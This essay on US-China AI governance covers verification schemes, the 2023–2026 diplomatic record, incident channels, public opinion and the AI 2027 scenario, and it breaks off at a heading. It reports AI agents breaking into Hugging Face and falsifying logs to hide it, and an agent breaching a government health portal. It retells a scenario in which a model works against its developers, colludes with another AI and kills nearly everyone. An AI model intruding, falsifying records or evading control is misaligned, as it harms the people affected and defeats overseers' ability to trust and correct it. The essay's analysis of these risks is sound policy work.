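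Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies continue to develop AGI under their own governments' rules, but that people and governments all over the world be able to buy their shares. Better corporate governance and protection against expropriation would make those shares worth having. The model requires no new world organisation. Bostrom calls it very imperfect and defends it mainly as practical, especially if AGI comes soon. Chinese investors could take part if the US government let them, and might then have something to lose if they sabotaged an American company.

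Bostrom's proposal would spread wealth more than power. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and The New Indian Express expects the listing to value the company at over $2 trillion. A 1 per cent stake would then cost over $20 billion, so poor countries would own very little. Foreign shareholders also couldn't stop the host government from taking over the company in a crisis, and the share structure wouldn't make any developer slow down.

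### How inspectors could check

Most of these designs depend on verification, which two reports from 2025 examine in detail: *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Both conclude that states could eventually check a wide range of agreements, though some of the technology does not exist yet. A full verification system would have five parts.

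Under one proposal, each country would declare its large data centres and list their chips and power supply. Governments could start doing this now. Inspectors would check the lists against satellite images and electricity records, and would visit the sites.

**Accounting for chips.** Because so few factories make advanced chips, officials could record each new one and follow it from owner to owner. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the chips recorded at a site. If 1 per cent were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This also works today for new chips, but chips that companies bought or smuggled before the agreement are harder to trace.

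**Finding undeclared sites.** Satellites could detect large data centres by their power lines, cooling equipment and heat, so the Dossier is only partly right that AI gives off nothing a satellite could see. What the agreement bans determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find. The figures below assume H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice and use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

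| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 9½ months |

A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary building and could break MIRI's limit within a month. A site that size would be unlikely to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run, so a treaty that banned only runs above that level would be much easier to enforce. The New Indian Express makes a similar point about the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere because other countries could detect them from a distance, but did not cover underground tests, which were harder to detect.

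Confirming what a declared site is computing is the least developed part of verification. Under MIRI's draft it is also the most important, because a large declared site could break the limit in less than a day. Satellites can't detect what chips are calculating, so inspectors would need instruments inside the site.

One verification method uses digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. The operator would store a complete record of its work on site and give inspectors only the fingerprints. The inspectors would then pick random segments, and a secure computer trusted by both sides would repeat the calculations. If the results matched the fingerprints, the record would be accurate, and the inspectors would learn nothing else. Devices on the network cables would check that the record left nothing out. Engineers understand the parts of this system, but nobody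 has shown that it can withstand a determined state at the scale of a modern data centre.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer customers' questions with it. That difference is shrinking because developers now do more of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which is much like ordinary use.

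**Protecting whistleblowers.** An engineer may know about a secret project long before satellite images reveal it. Governments can already offer whistleblowers rewards, anonymous reporting channels and asylum. These measures will probably work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who talks to foreigners risks prison.

Baker and colleagues group the methods for large sites into six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of detecting cheating, the chance of all six failing would be 1 in 64. The true figure would be higher, because a government that tampered with its chips would also pressure its staff.

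Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, are available now. The New Indian Express points out that his comparison with banking is flawed because bank examiners work for the regulator, while an AI company would invite the evaluators and keep a narrow right to redact what they write. The evaluators could be more independent if governments appointed and paid them. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express, but current Chinese rules don't provide for an ongoing presence of independent outsiders inside a laboratory.

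### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that each design works roughly as its supporters intend. Its entries are judgements, and people who expect a different kind of AI will rank the designs differently.

| Design | Risk of losing control | Concentration of power | Enforceability | Room for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and incident reports | Slightly lower | No change | Weak, since a government can hide an accident | Others can adopt the terms |
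| Joint research and red lines | Lower if developers use the results | Little change | Weak without common tests | Good, through national institutes |
| Amodei's pacing | Lower if companies spend the time on safety | Favours today's leading companies | Good inside companies with evaluators, poor in China | Little |
| Coalition of democracies | Depends on whether it races | High, and mostly American | Strong through the chip supply | Allies get a voice, others get terms |
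| Verified halt | Lowest while it lasts | Powerful inspectors, but nobody has superintelligence | Good for large sites, poor for research | All face limits and keep today's AI |
| MAGIC | Low if the one project is careful | Highest | Needs a ban everywhere else | Members share the benefits |
| Project on Intelsat's terms | Lower among allies, perhaps higher overall | High, with an American majority | Strong among members, none over China | Minority votes and profits |
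| Open global investment | Little change | Stays with companies and their governments | Through company law | Anyone who can afford shares |

Other countries do badly in most of these designs. The New Indian Express observes that everything Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers could respond by pooling their money and compute, which would give them more say in the standards they have to follow.

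### The danger of a strong world body

A body that could stop any government from training a forbidden model would need to know where the world's chips were, be able to enter any data centre, and get its members to punish a nuclear power. Whoever took control of it could halt everyone else's AI development while building their own AI. A bad national government has foreign rivals and its citizens can sometimes leave, but a world government would have no rivals, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse think its constitution might last so long. MAGIC is the most dangerous proposal because the same organisation would have the only AGI and the power to forbid others. A halt would be safer in this respect because its inspectors would have no AGI.

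Voting rules are the most obvious protection. Suppose the United States and China each had 30 per cent of the votes and all other countries shared the remaining 40 per cent. If decisions needed 65 per cent, either superpower could join with the rest to overrule the other. If they needed 75 per cent, each superpower would have a veto, and the two together would still need 15 per cent of the votes from other countries. A veto protects a country from abuse but also lets it block its own punishment, which is what Baruch and Gromyko argued about. The body could use different rules for different decisions. For example, technical staff might declare a violation without a vote, while any increase in the body's powers would need 75 per cent.

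If the body continues until members vote to abolish it, a superpower with a veto can keep it running against everyone else's wishes, but if it expires unless members renew it, that superpower can end it. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements and renegotiated them after a few years. The drawback of an expiry date for AI is that a country could stockpile chips and start a huge training run on the day the limits ended. Combining short renewal periods with limits on chip stocks that outlast the ban on training would reduce the temptation.

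An agreement can also avoid creating a single powerful body. Under Kokotajlo's deal, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator to capture. Baker and colleagues warn that verification itself needs guardrails against abuse, and the choice of equipment can provide some. A device that reports only whether a site has stayed within the limit is less useful to a tyrant than one that copies everything the site computes.

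Dividing power creates its own dangers. Kill switches would let each country enforce the deal without resorting to bombing, but they would also be a tempting first move in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

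## The diplomatic record to late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to far less than most of these designs would require. Nothing they signed or announced between November 2023 and November 2026 limits what either country may build or lets inspectors into a data centre. They have promised to talk, to warn each other of serious accidents and, by one American official's account, to keep people involved in military decisions.

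### Talks under Biden

In November 2023, at a summit in England, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named loss of control as one possible cause. They promised to study the risks together and to adopt policies that reflected them, though each country would choose its own. The declaration did not define a threshold of danger or require anyone to stop work on a model.

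Later that month Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

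According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, several Chinese technology agencies played a supporting role in the talks. Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington was mainly interested in security and technical risk.

The most specific agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but neither offered the other any way to check compliance. The agreement covers only the decision itself, so a country could still use AI to detect an attack, choose targets and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve the recommendation.

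### The return of the dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). They left its membership, agenda and timetable open. It would be the first such dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

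Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Another Fudan commentary noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, whereas diplomats had led the first round. Trade teams meet often, which makes them a fairly stable channel. But their job is to exchange concessions, and Fudan expected the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. If AI safety becomes part of a trade deal, a dispute over soybeans could interrupt the safety talks.

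Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that endorsement by presidents would not be enough to make such a dialogue work. Each country also needs agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on what the leaders decide. Without them, the result would be "a channel rather than a process".

Expectations for the September summit in Washington were low. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, described it as a maintenance check on earlier promises. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met the weekend before to discuss trade and AI, and Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Trump then said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward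 U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry announced the results the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes the ministry's announcement.

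| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Accidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

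The two governments agree on the substance and differ mainly over the name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had adopted Trump's term. The difference in name matters unless both sides mean all AI, as Trump's order does. An official who took "SI incidents" in the scientific sense would conclude there was nothing to report, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The two governments would therefore need a definition of an incident that does not depend on either term.

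The texts omit most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the channel is separate from the dialogue and has no start date. The White House did not name the agencies that would run it, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could matter as much for AI as the new channel does, because an AI accident that damaged a military network might look like the start of an attack.

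### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a real advance on September, but he said only that he expected it, and he did not specify which tests or whose models. He also said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was operating.

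Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

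The broader version would cover a drone's choice of target, whereas under the narrower one a general could approve an offensive on Monday and let machines choose every target until Friday. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") raises the same question of whether a commander must confirm each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

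The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's statement. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark on AI as Xi's own view. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima statement, although it would cover far more if both governments confirmed it.

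Xi may still have agreed. He had been calling for human control all year, and had accepted it for nuclear weapons in 2024. But China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their enemies, as the Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA, and a strict rule on human approval would slow them down. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

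On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, the day after he had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed anything that would control AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. When asked in an interview, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump revealed what he discussed privately with Xi Jinping").

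Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration in Shenzhen. In it they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Realitatea's list of the declaration's subjects includes strategic stability, oil products and UN reform, but not AI.

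It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Experts had expected it around the Shenzhen summit. The presidents discussed AI there, and officials may count that as the promised exchange, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in his reported CNBC remarks, described a formal session. Neither government has confirmed that the incident channel works. This delay is not yet a sign of failure, since eight weeks had passed between the fact sheet and the Shenzhen meeting, and the Moscow-Washington hotline took about ten weeks to open in 1963.

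Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December. Much of the preparation concerns chips and rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. Neither the action plan nor the guardrails have a published timetable, so Miami is the next obvious occasion to put something about AI in writing.

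### How an incident channel would work

The channel depends on domestic reporting rules, which neither country has fully in place. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but both deadlines are far too slow if agents are attacking a foreign network. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules were not designed for AI agents that misbehave inside a laboratory.

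The governments would then need a threshold for warning each other. Paul Triolo's example, an agent breaking into computers in either country, sets a low one. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but so many more that officials might start to ignore them. Chan's would produce few false alarms, but the warning might arrive after the hospital had lost its systems.

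Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can admit to an accident fairly easily but will rarely give notice of its own attack. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo expects that each country will also need dedicated technical staff to judge what has happened, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. They would have to know their counterparts by name and practise with them, because a Treasury official who receives a warning cannot tell from the message whether an AI agent is still running.

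Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If either target had been Chinese, a warning from Washington would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the breach in time, told the US government and worked out which logs were false.

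The receiving government also has to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials trace an attack to American computers and think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate operation. Suppose also that Washington would always report a real accident, but would falsely claim one in 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. After such a message, the chance of an accident is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent. If Washington also sent technical records that it could fake convincingly in 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent.

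Those records could also reveal how a model works or where a company's security is weak. Triolo therefore thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two countries protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as the time of the incident, the systems affected, and whether the agent has stopped.

Another problem is that Beijing sometimes refuses to talk during a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A channel run by technical staff might survive such disputes better than one that depends on ministers, since an engineer's warning about a runaway agent implies no political concession.

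### The UN and the summits

Most governments are outside the bilateral talks and have tried to build wider arrangements. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss it. The panel can't make rules, and neither body covers military AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. China supports both bodies. The panel can still be useful without American approval, because scientists anywhere can assess published research, but it would need American companies' help to study their unreleased models.

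The record of the international summits on AI shows how often one of the two countries has stayed out:

| Summit document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| AI safety, Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| General AI policy, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| General AI policy, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
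| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The civilian summits have kept both countries involved partly by moving from catastrophic risks towards subjects such as access and economic benefits, on which general promises are easy to make. The military summits have moved towards more specific commitments. At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, but the United States and China declined to join them. Nine months later, Bessent announced an understanding between the two on much the same subject. They may prefer a private commitment to each other, or one that is not written down.

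### Rival groupings and other countries

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would give it a forum of its own. When Beijing presented the idea at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, more than 30 countries attended a round table, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, InfoCom reported. Attending did not make them members, and several are close American partners. At the conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times.

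The United States prefers smaller groups organised around supply chains. Its Pax Silica initiative, launched in December 2025, brings together countries such as Japan, South Korea and Israel to secure everything from minerals to data centres. India joined in February 2026. Members can hope for investment and reliable access to chips. Qatar, which had attended China's round table, joined Pax Silica in January 2026, so a rich middle power can apparently deal with both sides for now.

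But America's partners can't be sure what they will receive. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ. If he did this, countries that had offered land, money and electricity for American data centres would lose much of what they hoped to gain, and renting Chinese computing power would look more attractive. The ban would also undercut the White House's plan to export American AI.

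Poorer countries gain most from the competition when both powers want their business. They can download Chinese models for free, and Beijing offers training and joint laboratories. But they lack influence over the risks. A bilateral channel would not have helped Australia, because neither superpower has promised to warn a third country when an AI agent from one of its companies breaks into a hospital or ministry there. Smaller countries could ask for copies of the warnings the two powers exchange, or set up a common reporting system that the two powers could join later. The UN bodies give them a voice at little cost but cannot make a company in California or Hangzhou answer questions.

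An agreement between the two powers could nevertheless benefit everyone else. Making Chinese or American models safer would benefit users everywhere, and a war started by a misread cyberattack would affect other countries too. Other governments therefore have good reason to want the talks to succeed, even if they are not taking part.

### Whether more is possible

Chris McGuire thinks these modest results may be near the most the relationship can bear, because the competition is so close. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each is wary of terms that might help the other. Events in November support his view. The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Trump repeated the next day that "whoever wins SI wins". Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens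 his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", which would mean that a dialogue without decisions suits Xi well.

Sisson, by contrast, thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. The two governments did progress in 2026, from a promise to talk in May to a channel in September and a broader agenda by November. Trump also went from wanting to leave everything as it was to announcing guardrails eight weeks later. KJZZ connects the announcement with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If accidents at home changed his mind, more of them may lead to more cooperation. But he could reverse himself as quickly, and from January the new Congress may press him to be tougher on China.

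McGuire is probably right about anything that would slow either country down or make it reveal secrets. There is no evidence from 2026 that Washington would trade away chip controls or that Beijing would admit inspectors. But the governments have not yet taken several steps that would require them to give up almost nothing. They could name the agencies that run the channel, write down what counts as an incident, send a test message, and publish the military understanding in both languages. Even McGuire thinks dialogue can build confidence, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit". These steps require little trust, so lack of trust will be a poor excuse if the two presidents leave Miami without taking any of them.

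## Surveys, forecasts and simulation exercises

Any deal that Trump reaches in Miami will need some support from American voters. Most of them want the United States to lead in AI, but would not give up safety rules to achieve that.

### What Americans want

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults on how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. In that survey, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of these, 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose at least 6.

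The RAND and Pew surveys nearly agree, although RAND describes its result as a "resounding yes" to treating AI as a contest that America must win and Pew's numbers look lukewarm. In both, about four in ten people care a great deal and about three-quarters care at least a little, if a 6 on RAND's scale, one step above the middle, counts as caring a little. Pew found large gaps by party (54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats care a great deal) and by age (56 per cent of people over 65 and 26 per cent of those under 30).

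Surveys that make people choose between speed and safety give much more lopsided results:

| Survey | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
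| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no rules | 63% to 17% |

The top row comes from Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and the others from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute favours regulation, but a campaigner could easily mislead people with its results. Among the same respondents, support for a ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no rules and 21 per cent when it was mandatory standards. Anyone who quotes a poll on banning AI should therefore state which alternative respondents were given.

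### When the question mentions China

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules usually argue that the rules would let China win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, put that argument to 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. But in a survey by the same company a year earlier, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

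When the America's New Majority Project asked which was the greater risk to American safety, more people chose the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI than chose rapid AI development in the United States. A voter could consistently give that answer and still want safety rules, because they may see both as dangers.

Pollsters can measure how mentioning China affects people's answers only by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2018 experiment, came close, though everyone in it first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles. One argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using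 AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said how far they agreed with spending more on military AI to keep up with China, and with cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead barely changed respondents' answers. The one that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military spending by 27 per cent, and the one that quoted Hawking had little effect. The article about staying ahead may have done so little because the opening text had already made respondents think about the race. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned China. It is also eight years old, and most Americans had never used a chatbot then.

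Its most useful finding may be that people weakly agreed with both policies and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many Americans evidently don't see competing and cooperating as opposites. A more recent Third Way poll, which was not about AI, found that 69 per cent wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align.

### Whether superintelligence should wait

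The most quoted figure on superintelligence is that 64 per cent of Americans want it delayed until it is safe or never built. It comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The figure combines the 30 per cent who thought superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

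Few people have a settled opinion about superintelligence, so the survey had to explain it. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also rated six reasons to build it and six reasons not to, one of which was human extinction. The order of the published results suggests that they did this before giving their overall view. If so, they had thought about the subject more than most people have, but they had also just been asked to consider extinction.

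In the same survey, 59 per cent said that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 59 and 64 add up to 123, at least 23 per cent of respondents must have held both views. The 64 per cent figure doesn't show what those people would want if China refused to wait, a situation an American president might face.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence and sometimes overstates its own poll. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95 per cent included people who were unsure and the roughly 11 per cent of respondents who would leave development to normal business processes. The poll does support the weaker claim that people who want to wait or never build superintelligence outnumber those content with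 fast or business-led development by four to one.

### Who people think is ahead

Measurements of AI models put the United States several months ahead of China, but Americans are more likely to think China is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent weren't sure. People who used chatbots were no less likely than others to choose China.

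People in other countries have a similar impression. The consultancy Public First polled over 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In 11 of them, respondents tended to think China was leading in AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. At least 40 per cent thought so in Canada, Britain and France. But people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, and were divided on Chinese models, The Next Web reports.

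Some respondents may have been thinking of Chinese robots and electric cars, or of headlines about DeepSeek. The mistake could still affect policy. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and this imaginary "missile gap" helped justify building more American ones. Nearly two-thirds of Americans now think China's power equals or exceeds their own country's, according to Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment. A president who wanted to race would find many voters ready to believe the country had to catch up.

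### Opinion in China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) has the best comparison of Chinese and American opinion. It is based on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary regulations and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. These features were combined at random, so the choices show how much each one mattered.

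Across all seven countries, people chose regulations that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. The preference was strong in the United States but weaker in China, where a result at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if people had no preference.

People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. International rules were therefore least popular in the two countries that would have to negotiate a US-China agreement. The regulations in the survey didn't mention the rival country, however, and someone who dislikes international bodies in general might still accept a deal that restrained it.

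This kind of survey works fairly well in China because respondents don't have to criticise the government. There is also some evidence that they weren't just repeating the official line, since Chinese respondents preferred national rules while Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Direct questions are less reliable, because few people would tell a stranger that the Party should not control superintelligence, and a polling company might not dare to ask. A survey also can't show what Chinese people would think if their newspapers could carry free debate about the government's AI policy.

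The Jamestown Foundation surveyed students at elite Chinese universities and found less support for pausing AI development than American polls found in 2023, when 51 to 61 per cent of adults favoured a pause. These students are not representative of the Chinese public, but some of them will become the engineers and officials who make decisions about AI.

### Researchers and forecasters

AI researchers are worried too, though they disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 of them in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Wording therefore affects experts' answers as well as the public's.

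An international average like this can hide differences between countries. In a similar survey from 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take 74. Those forecasts are now badly out of date, but they give reason not to assume that Chinese and American researchers see the risks alike. Joint statements, such as the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, can't settle the question, because the scientists involved chose to take part and may not represent their colleagues.

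In late 2024 the Atlantic Council surveyed 357 strategists and other specialists in global affairs. About 65 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and 40 per cent expected a world war in that time. These figures are shares of respondents and don't measure the probability of war. If every respondent thought an invasion 55 per cent likely, all of them might say they expected one.

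A forecast of which country will lead in AI means little unless the forecaster defines "lead", because the United States could have the best models while China had the most robots. Forecasts of an international agreement likewise depend on what counts as one. The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen would qualify under a loose definition, but not under one that required a signed text.

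Americans surveyed by GovAI in 2018 put the chance of cooperation with China at 48 per cent for making AI follow human values and 40 per cent for preventing abusive surveillance.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario about the rivalry. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, and a Chinese national project stays a few months behind. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them. Their memo about this leaks to the press in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

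In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model because China is close behind. The model designs a successor that serves the model's own goals. This successor makes a sham peace with China's AI, which has also escaped human control, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using the suspect model and builds safer ones. It has time for this because the US government has pooled the computing power of other American companies. The American AI then strikes a deal with China's AI, which betrays the Chinese government. The Communist Party falls, and a small American committee holds enormous power.

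Events in both endings depend mostly on the rivalry, because it gives the committee its only good reason to take the risk. Neither ending has the two governments stopping together before anyone builds superintelligence, and the same is true of Anthropic's two versions of 2028. Readers may conclude that a larger American lead is the only way to be safe, but the authors simply didn't write an ending about a joint halt, and they say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

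In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on track. In the scenario, the committee makes its decision 30 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, the decision would come after about 46 months, in early 2029. The grades are little help in judging the scenario's account of the rivalry, because the theft, the decision and everything that follows were still in the future. The scenario could therefore be nearly right about the speed of AI but quite wrong about what Beijing would do.

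### A war game about the race

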